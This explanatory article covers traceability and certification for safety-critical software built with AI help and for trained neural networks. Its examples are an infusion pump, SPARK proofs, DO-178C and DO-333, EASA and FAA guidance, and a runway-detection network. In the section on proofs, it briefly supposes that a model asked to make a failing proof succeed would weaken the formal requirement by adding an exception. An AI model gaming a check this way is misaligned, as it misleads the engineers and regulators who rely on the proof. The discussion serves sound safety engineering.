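Human programmers have this problem too. Nogueira and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. So the pump's maker shouldn't assume that two engineers are fully independent either, though they are less likely to share a mistake if only one of them has read the code.

Keeping an AI tester from reading the code takes some effort. An engineer at AdaCore asked an agent to write tests based on requirements. The tests reached 98% coverage, but the agent had also read the code, which influenced the tests. The engineer advises restricting what agents can open.

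DO-178C requires some checks to be independent, but it isn't obvious who counts as the code's author when an engineer prompts a model and reviews the result. The cautious answer is to treat that engineer as the author and have somebody else judge whether the code meets its requirements. A second session of the model could help that person, but using it in their place would raise the question of whether the model must be qualified as a tool.

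### Could conventional checks do most of the work?

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes almost fully automating the development of car software under ISO 26262. AI tools would design the architecture, write the code and tests, and carry out reviews, with minimal human intervention. Conventional tools would check the results using code coverage and static analysis, which looks for errors without running the program. Slotosch describes the concept as primarily theoretical, with no practical experience behind it.

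Coverage is a weak safeguard here. In the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, the tests in both rows of the table executed more than 95% of lines on average for every model, yet missed at least three-quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that describing the intended behavior to a model in words improved its tests, but not enough to make them reliable. Static analysis can find an overflow or an uninitialized variable, but it can't check SW-2's requirement for a nurse unless somebody has expressed that rule in a form the tool can process.

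In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) sort uses of language models by how much autonomy the model has, how much harm an error could do, and how easily people can observe what it produced. An engineer can easily check a proposed link from SW-2 to a test by opening both items, but would struggle to spot an unstated decision inside 2,000 lines of generated code. Thomas and Wagner also warn that engineers may trust the tools too much or reject them without good reason. The paper analyzes possible uses, so it gives no error rates.

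### How a proof changes a link

A trace link records a claim that the code satisfies a requirement. Tests support that claim for the inputs tested, while a formal proof can establish it for every input. For a proof, the team writes the requirement in mathematical notation, and a program called a prover checks whether the code always meets it.

In SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof, the team attaches the requirement to the function as a contract. LL-2 requires the software to command the motor to stop if it detects air and the pump isn't priming (filling a new tube before a nurse connects it). In simplified form, the contract might be:

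```
procedure Stop_On_Air
  with Post =>
    (if Air_Detected and not Priming
     then Motor_Command = Off);
```

"Post" introduces a condition that must hold whenever the function finishes. The function itself calls `Stop_Motor` if there is air and the pump isn't priming, and otherwise does nothing. The prover considers both routes through it:

1. If there is air and the pump isn't priming, the function calls `Stop_Motor`. That has its own contract, which guarantees that the command is now "off", so the condition holds.
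2. In every other case, the "if" part of the condition is false, so the contract demands nothing and the condition holds again.

A proof can show that a function meets its specification for every input, which no test can do for a function with millions of possible inputs. Kleppmann points out that a model can write both the function and the proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

But the proof shows only that the code satisfies the contract. A function that always switched the motor off would satisfy it too, and the pump would never deliver any fluid. The contract also leaves out the half-second limit in SW-1, and the proof assumes that the motor obeys the command.

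Proof can also connect two levels of requirements. Suppose the team writes SW-1 formally, as "whenever there is an air signal, command the motor to stop within half a second", and uses a prover to check whether the low-level requirements guarantee it. The proof fails because LL-2 makes an exception for priming, and the failure reveals this exception, which a search of the matrix would miss. However, if the team asks a model to make the proof succeed, the model could do so by adding "unless priming" to the formal version of SW-1, so somebody has to compare that version with the original.

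| Link | What a proof can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 (air in a vein) to SYS-1 | Nothing about real patients | Whether stopping the motor prevents the harm |
| SW-1 to LL-1 and LL-2 | That the detailed requirements guarantee the general one | Whether the formal versions mean what the originals mean |
| LL-2 to `stop_on_air()` | That the function meets its contract for every input | Whether the contract leaves anything out |

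### What DO-333 allows

Under DO-333, the formal methods supplement published alongside DO-178C in 2011, an avionics team may use formal analysis in place of some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C would otherwise require. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as true. The team must also justify its assumptions and show that it translated the requirements correctly into formal notation.

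Trace links remain necessary because they identify which proof supports which requirement. A proof about `stop_on_air()` would not lead anyone to examine `purge_line()`. Structural coverage would normally help expose a function like this, but it measures which code the tests execute. A team that replaces those tests with proofs must therefore show in other ways that its requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing extra.

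Proof also doesn't remove the need to run the software on the real hardware. If the team's proofs cover the source code, it must show that the results still hold for the compiled object code. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* lists similar work that remains after an AI-assisted SPARK proof: checking the generated machine code, observing the program as it runs, and considering whether the prover has a fault. It adds that testers can execute the contracts during tests, so proof and testing both check the same contracts.

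### What does it mean to prove every line?

AdaCore announced GNAT Foundry in November 2026. In *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, AdaCore describes the product as combining AI-written code with SPARK proof and links to requirements, and promises that it "proves every line". This is the vendor's own description, so it shows what AdaCore offers but not how well the product works on a certified project.

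The value of the promise depends on which property the prover establishes. The most basic is the absence of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. A much stronger one is functional correctness, which means that the code meets its requirement. `purge_line()` could be proved free of run-time errors and still push air into a patient.

Functional correctness is harder to prove than the absence of run-time errors. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, including cryptography and internet protocols. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations, the individual statements it has to establish. These proofs showed functional correctness for selected components, but only the absence of run-time errors for the rest. In the automotive study, the tools could verify the engineers' version of one module but none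 of the versions that language models wrote. A failed proof leaves the trace link without the evidence the team wanted, though the code may still be correct.

Independence matters here as well. LL-1 requires the software to treat three consecutive readings as air. If a model misread this as ten and wrote both the contract and the code, the prover would confirm that the code waits for ten. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the right assumptions. The pump's team would do well to have a person write the contracts, or at least check each one against its requirement. A contract is usually much shorter than its code and proof, so this is a better use of a reviewer's time than reading everything the model produced.

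### The proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed how much less effort it now takes to construct proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, which would once have taken experts years.

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests try only some of the possible inputs, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that the programs will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 MB. The guarantee applies to 239 starting points in the libraries, and to a mathematical model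 of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. That is too much for people to review by hand, but a proof checker does it instead. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. The proofs are about compiled code, so they avoid the problem of instructions that the compiler adds.

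For most of these libraries, the proofs don't show that the code produces the right output. A library that read an image and returned a blank one could meet the same specification. As one exception, OpenNET reports that Claude proved that compression code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for its format. That is closer to a requirement like the pump's. None of the proofs starts from a hazard, because these are general-purpose libraries and the harm would depend on the product that used them.

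Even so, trying to prove that the software couldn't crash could have helped expose Ariane 5's conversion error. A prover would have rejected the unprotected conversion until the engineers stated a range for the rocket's horizontal velocity. If they had entered Ariane 4's range, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have failed. But the assumption would have been written beside the code, where a reviewer could have compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory.

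## Can a trained neural network be traced to its requirements?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on numbers called weights, which a computer sets by training the network on examples. A team can link a requirement to those examples, to the training process and to tests of the finished network, but it can't identify which weights implement the requirement.

Suppose an aircraft has a camera in its nose and a neural network that looks for the runway in each image. A display shows the pilots the result as a cross-check on their other instruments. Requirement RW-1 is that the network must find the runway in at least 99.9% of the images that contain one, and RW-2 is that it must not report a runway where there is none. The hazard is that the pilots line the aircraft up with the wrong strip of ground.

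### Where the chain stops

During training, a program shows the network an image in which someone has marked the runway, measures the error in the network's answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as the weight increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times over perhaps 200,000 images. Each weight is then the sum of many small adjustments, some from images of night landings, some from wet runways and some from empty fields. Each weight therefore serves all the requirements a little, so a reviewer can't trace it to a single one.

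The team could link RW-1 to the whole file of weights, much as the infusion pump's team could link a requirement to a file of 2,000 lines. But the pump's team could replace its link with a finer one. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, also say that the chain breaks because people can't interpret the weights.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes a study for EASA that calls the link from requirements to implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". It also criticizes networks for giving different outputs for the same input. Bezzecchi and colleagues more accurately describe the outputs as neither random nor unpredictable. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same image, and the uncertainty is about its outputs for images nobody has tested it on.

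### Why full coverage doesn't reveal unintended behavior

Structural coverage, the measure of which code the tests exercised, can help a team find functions like the pump's `purge_line()` that no requirement calls for. A network has no separate function to find. Imagine one so small that it computes a single score and reports a runway if the score is above zero:

score = 2 × (parallel edges) + 3 × (painted stripes) − 4

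The numbers 2, 3 and −4 came from training on images in which nearly every runway had fresh paint.

| Image | Parallel edges | Painted stripes | Score | Reports a runway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway in clear weather | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, correctly |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | −4 | No, correctly |
| Snow-covered runway | 1 | 0 | −2 | No, wrongly |
| Parking lot with bold markings | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes, wrongly |

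The first two images execute every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision. Because the decision has only one condition, even MC/DC, the strictest of the coverage measures, requires nothing more. Both tests pass, and the team can report full coverage of a network that mistakes parking lots for runways. The same line of arithmetic produces the right and wrong answers, so there is no faulty branch to remove. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that in real networks every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, and a single test can reach 100% coverage.

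The effects of a change are also hard to contain. If the team adds 500 images of snow-covered runways and trains the network again, every weight can change, and the network may get worse at night landings. The runway team therefore has to rerun all its tests, whereas the pump's team could use its links to decide which tests to rerun after editing one function.

### What a team can link instead

EASA describes a set of substitutes in a concept paper from March 2024. Engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through the tests. EASA draws it as a W, which is two Vs in a row. In the first V, the team prepares data, trains the model and checks it. In the second, the team installs the model on the aircraft's computer and checks it again. The W came from an earlier project with Daedalean, a company that developed camera-based flight systems, and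 Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) extended the approach.

The team first defines the system's operating domain, which for the runway display means ranges for distance, visibility, light and so on. It then defines a second domain for the network, which can be narrower and can include properties of the camera, such as blur from vibration. EASA asks the team to trace the second domain to the first. If the aircraft may land in one kilometer of visibility but the network's domain covers only three kilometers or more, the trace shows the difference, and someone has to decide what the display should do between one and three kilometers.

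The next requirements concern the data, including its accuracy, labels, origin and how well it represents the operating domain. One method in EASA's paper is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Ten ranges of distance, four of light, five of weather and four runway surfaces give 800 boxes, so 100 images per box would require 80,000. An empty box is an obvious gap, like an empty cell in a trace matrix. But the method misses backgrounds that nobody thought to include, such as a parking lot beside the airport, and EASA concedes that no one can list every possible background. It expects judgments about completeness to take extensive expert work in each case.

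The team must also be able to trace each dataset to its sources and reproduce every operation on it. If a labeler misplaced the runway's corners in all the images from one airport, the team could use the traceability records to find those images and every version of the network trained on them.

For safety-related uses, the test images must not include any training images. This rule is weak for video because neighboring frames from the same approach are different data points but nearly the same picture. The team would do better to reserve whole airports for testing.

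Some requirements emerge only during this work. Suppose the network misses runways when the sun is low and straight ahead, and the team excludes that condition from the network's domain. EASA treats such a decision as a derived requirement, which has to go to the safety assessment. The safety analysts might object that pilots landing into a sunset are dazzled too, and are likely to rely on the display then.

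EASA's objectives for training, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize them, include measuring performance on independent data and giving numerical limits on how much worse the network may do on images it hasn't seen. The development team must also document how it converts the trained model for use on the aircraft. For example, it might round the weights to save memory, which could shift the runway's position on the display.

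*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) covers the last step, installing the trained model on the aircraft. The development team writes an exact description of the model and then shows that the installed version behaves identically. Ordinary traceability is possible again at this step, because an engineer can link each operation in the description to the code that performs it. But those links show only that the aircraft runs the network the team trained, including any errors it learned in training.

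Finally, the team tests the finished model against its requirements. To be 95% confident of meeting RW-1, it would need to test about 3,000 independent images without a miss. A camera taking 30 frames a second would record 3,600 in two one-minute approaches, but those frames would not be independent because they would show at most two runways in two sets of conditions. An overall figure can also hide a dangerous weakness. If 50 of 100,000 test images show snow and the network misses only those 50, it still succeeds on 99.95% of the images and passes. The team therefore needs separate results for each important condition.

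With those results, there is still a path from hazard to test, running from the danger of misleading the pilots to RW-1, then to the condition "snow on the runway", the test images that show it, and the results. This path bypasses the network, much as the path from H-1 to T-1 in the pump's matrix bypassed the code. But the runway team has lost the backward trace, which would have led someone to ask why the network responds to painted stripes.

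Formal proof can fill part of this gap for small networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how the Reluplex tool proved ten properties of early aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Those networks take a few numbers as input, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so engineers can define mathematically what should happen. Nobody can define mathematically which grids of pixels contain a runway, but a team can prove narrower properties, for example that no small change in brightness makes the network miss the runway in a particular picture.

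### The unfinished aviation standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has worked on guidance for machine learning in aviation, to be published under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. It had not been published by early December 2026, when EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The page gives a date of June 2027 for the companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning.

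The committee had earlier aimed for June 2026. Its slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), prepared for a meeting with the FAA, report about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. In them, the committee also acknowledges that the low-level design a machine produces doesn't trace directly to functional needs. The standard would leave DO-178C in place for the code that runs the network and add a layer above it for data, training and checks on the model.

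The standard's first edition will cover only networks that learn from labeled examples before installation and don't change afterwards, and only up to Level C. The runway display might qualify if it is used as a cross-check. The team couldn't use the standard for an autopilot that relied on the same network to land in fog, because a failure could destroy the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement yet on guidance for Levels A and B.

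### Cars and the AMLAS method

Car makers already have a specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults, and on ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, as when low sun blinds a working camera. The team derives safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, then uses them to derive requirements for the datasets. The datasets have their own lifecycle, with design, checking and maintenance. The team also writes an assurance argument and monitors the system after release. Unlike the aviation draft, ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't exclude the highest integrity levels, so more depends on whether each maker's argument is sound.

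AMLAS is a method for writing such an argument, published in 2021 by Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York. It has six stages: setting the scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. For the runway display, the team would have to argue that its data requirements are sufficient for RW-1, and a reader could object that they omit parking lots. A link from RW-1 to a dataset gives the reader much less to dispute. AMLAS is guidance, and no regulator requires it. It also starts from the safety requirements of the wider system, so it won't correct them if they are wrong.

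### Guidance first or applications first?

EASA chose to write its guidance before approving applications. It published its first roadmap in 2020 and proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

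The FAA began with applications, and its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts with lower-risk uses and keeps existing methods except where they prove inadequate. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a compact network and classed the function as Level D. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules.

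The case shows that an approval route exists, but it is an easy case because Collins could presumably use the old algorithm to calculate the right answer for any test input. No such algorithm exists for runway images, so people have to label them. Cofer also works for Collins, and Bezzecchi and Fabre work for helicopter makers, so all three employers would benefit from a workable approval route.

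Like other prescriptive standards, the European rules are predictable but may not suit a new product. Under the American approach, regulators learn from real evidence, but each applicant has to negotiate, and the lessons may not transfer. The difference is narrowing in practice, since EASA also handles early applications case by case and both authorities take part in the work on ED-324.

### Do these links show behavior or only process?

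Supporters of the new standards have a reasonable case for limited functions. The network doesn't change in service, the domain is narrow, and a pilot can ignore a poor recommendation. If the altitude function is wrong, the aircraft burns more fuel. Links from requirements to data and test results, together with ordinary checks on the surrounding software, seem sufficient for such functions.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft of ED-324 emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the deployed system. The agency wants requirements on measurable characteristics of the model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behavior outside the operating domain. For the runway display, the team might have to show how far the reported runway position shifts when the image gets 5% darker, and what the network does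 with a picture of a highway.

This objection is strong against the records of data and training, which can be perfect even if the network has learned to look for paint. It is weaker against the whole set of links, because the set includes tests of the finished model, and a reviewer can't interpret those tests without knowing where the images came from. A 99.9% success rate means little if half the test airports were also in the training data. The FAA is right to put the measurements first, but it will need many of the same records to know whether to trust them.

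Neither kind of evidence yet supports a function whose failure could be catastrophic. One response is to stop relying on the network alone. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the FAA on research that ended in September 2024, assesses run-time assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the system in operation and limits the harm it can do. The report also recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, which is closer to the European approach than to the FAA's own roadmap.

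A monitor for the runway display could compare the network's answer with the aircraft's satellite position and a database of runways, and blank the display if they differ by more than 30 meters. Engineers could write the monitor as conventional code and trace every line to a requirement, and it would reject the parking lot even if no one had anticipated that error. But the monitor works only while the satellite signal is good, so the pilots would lose it if someone jammed the signal, which is when they most need the camera.
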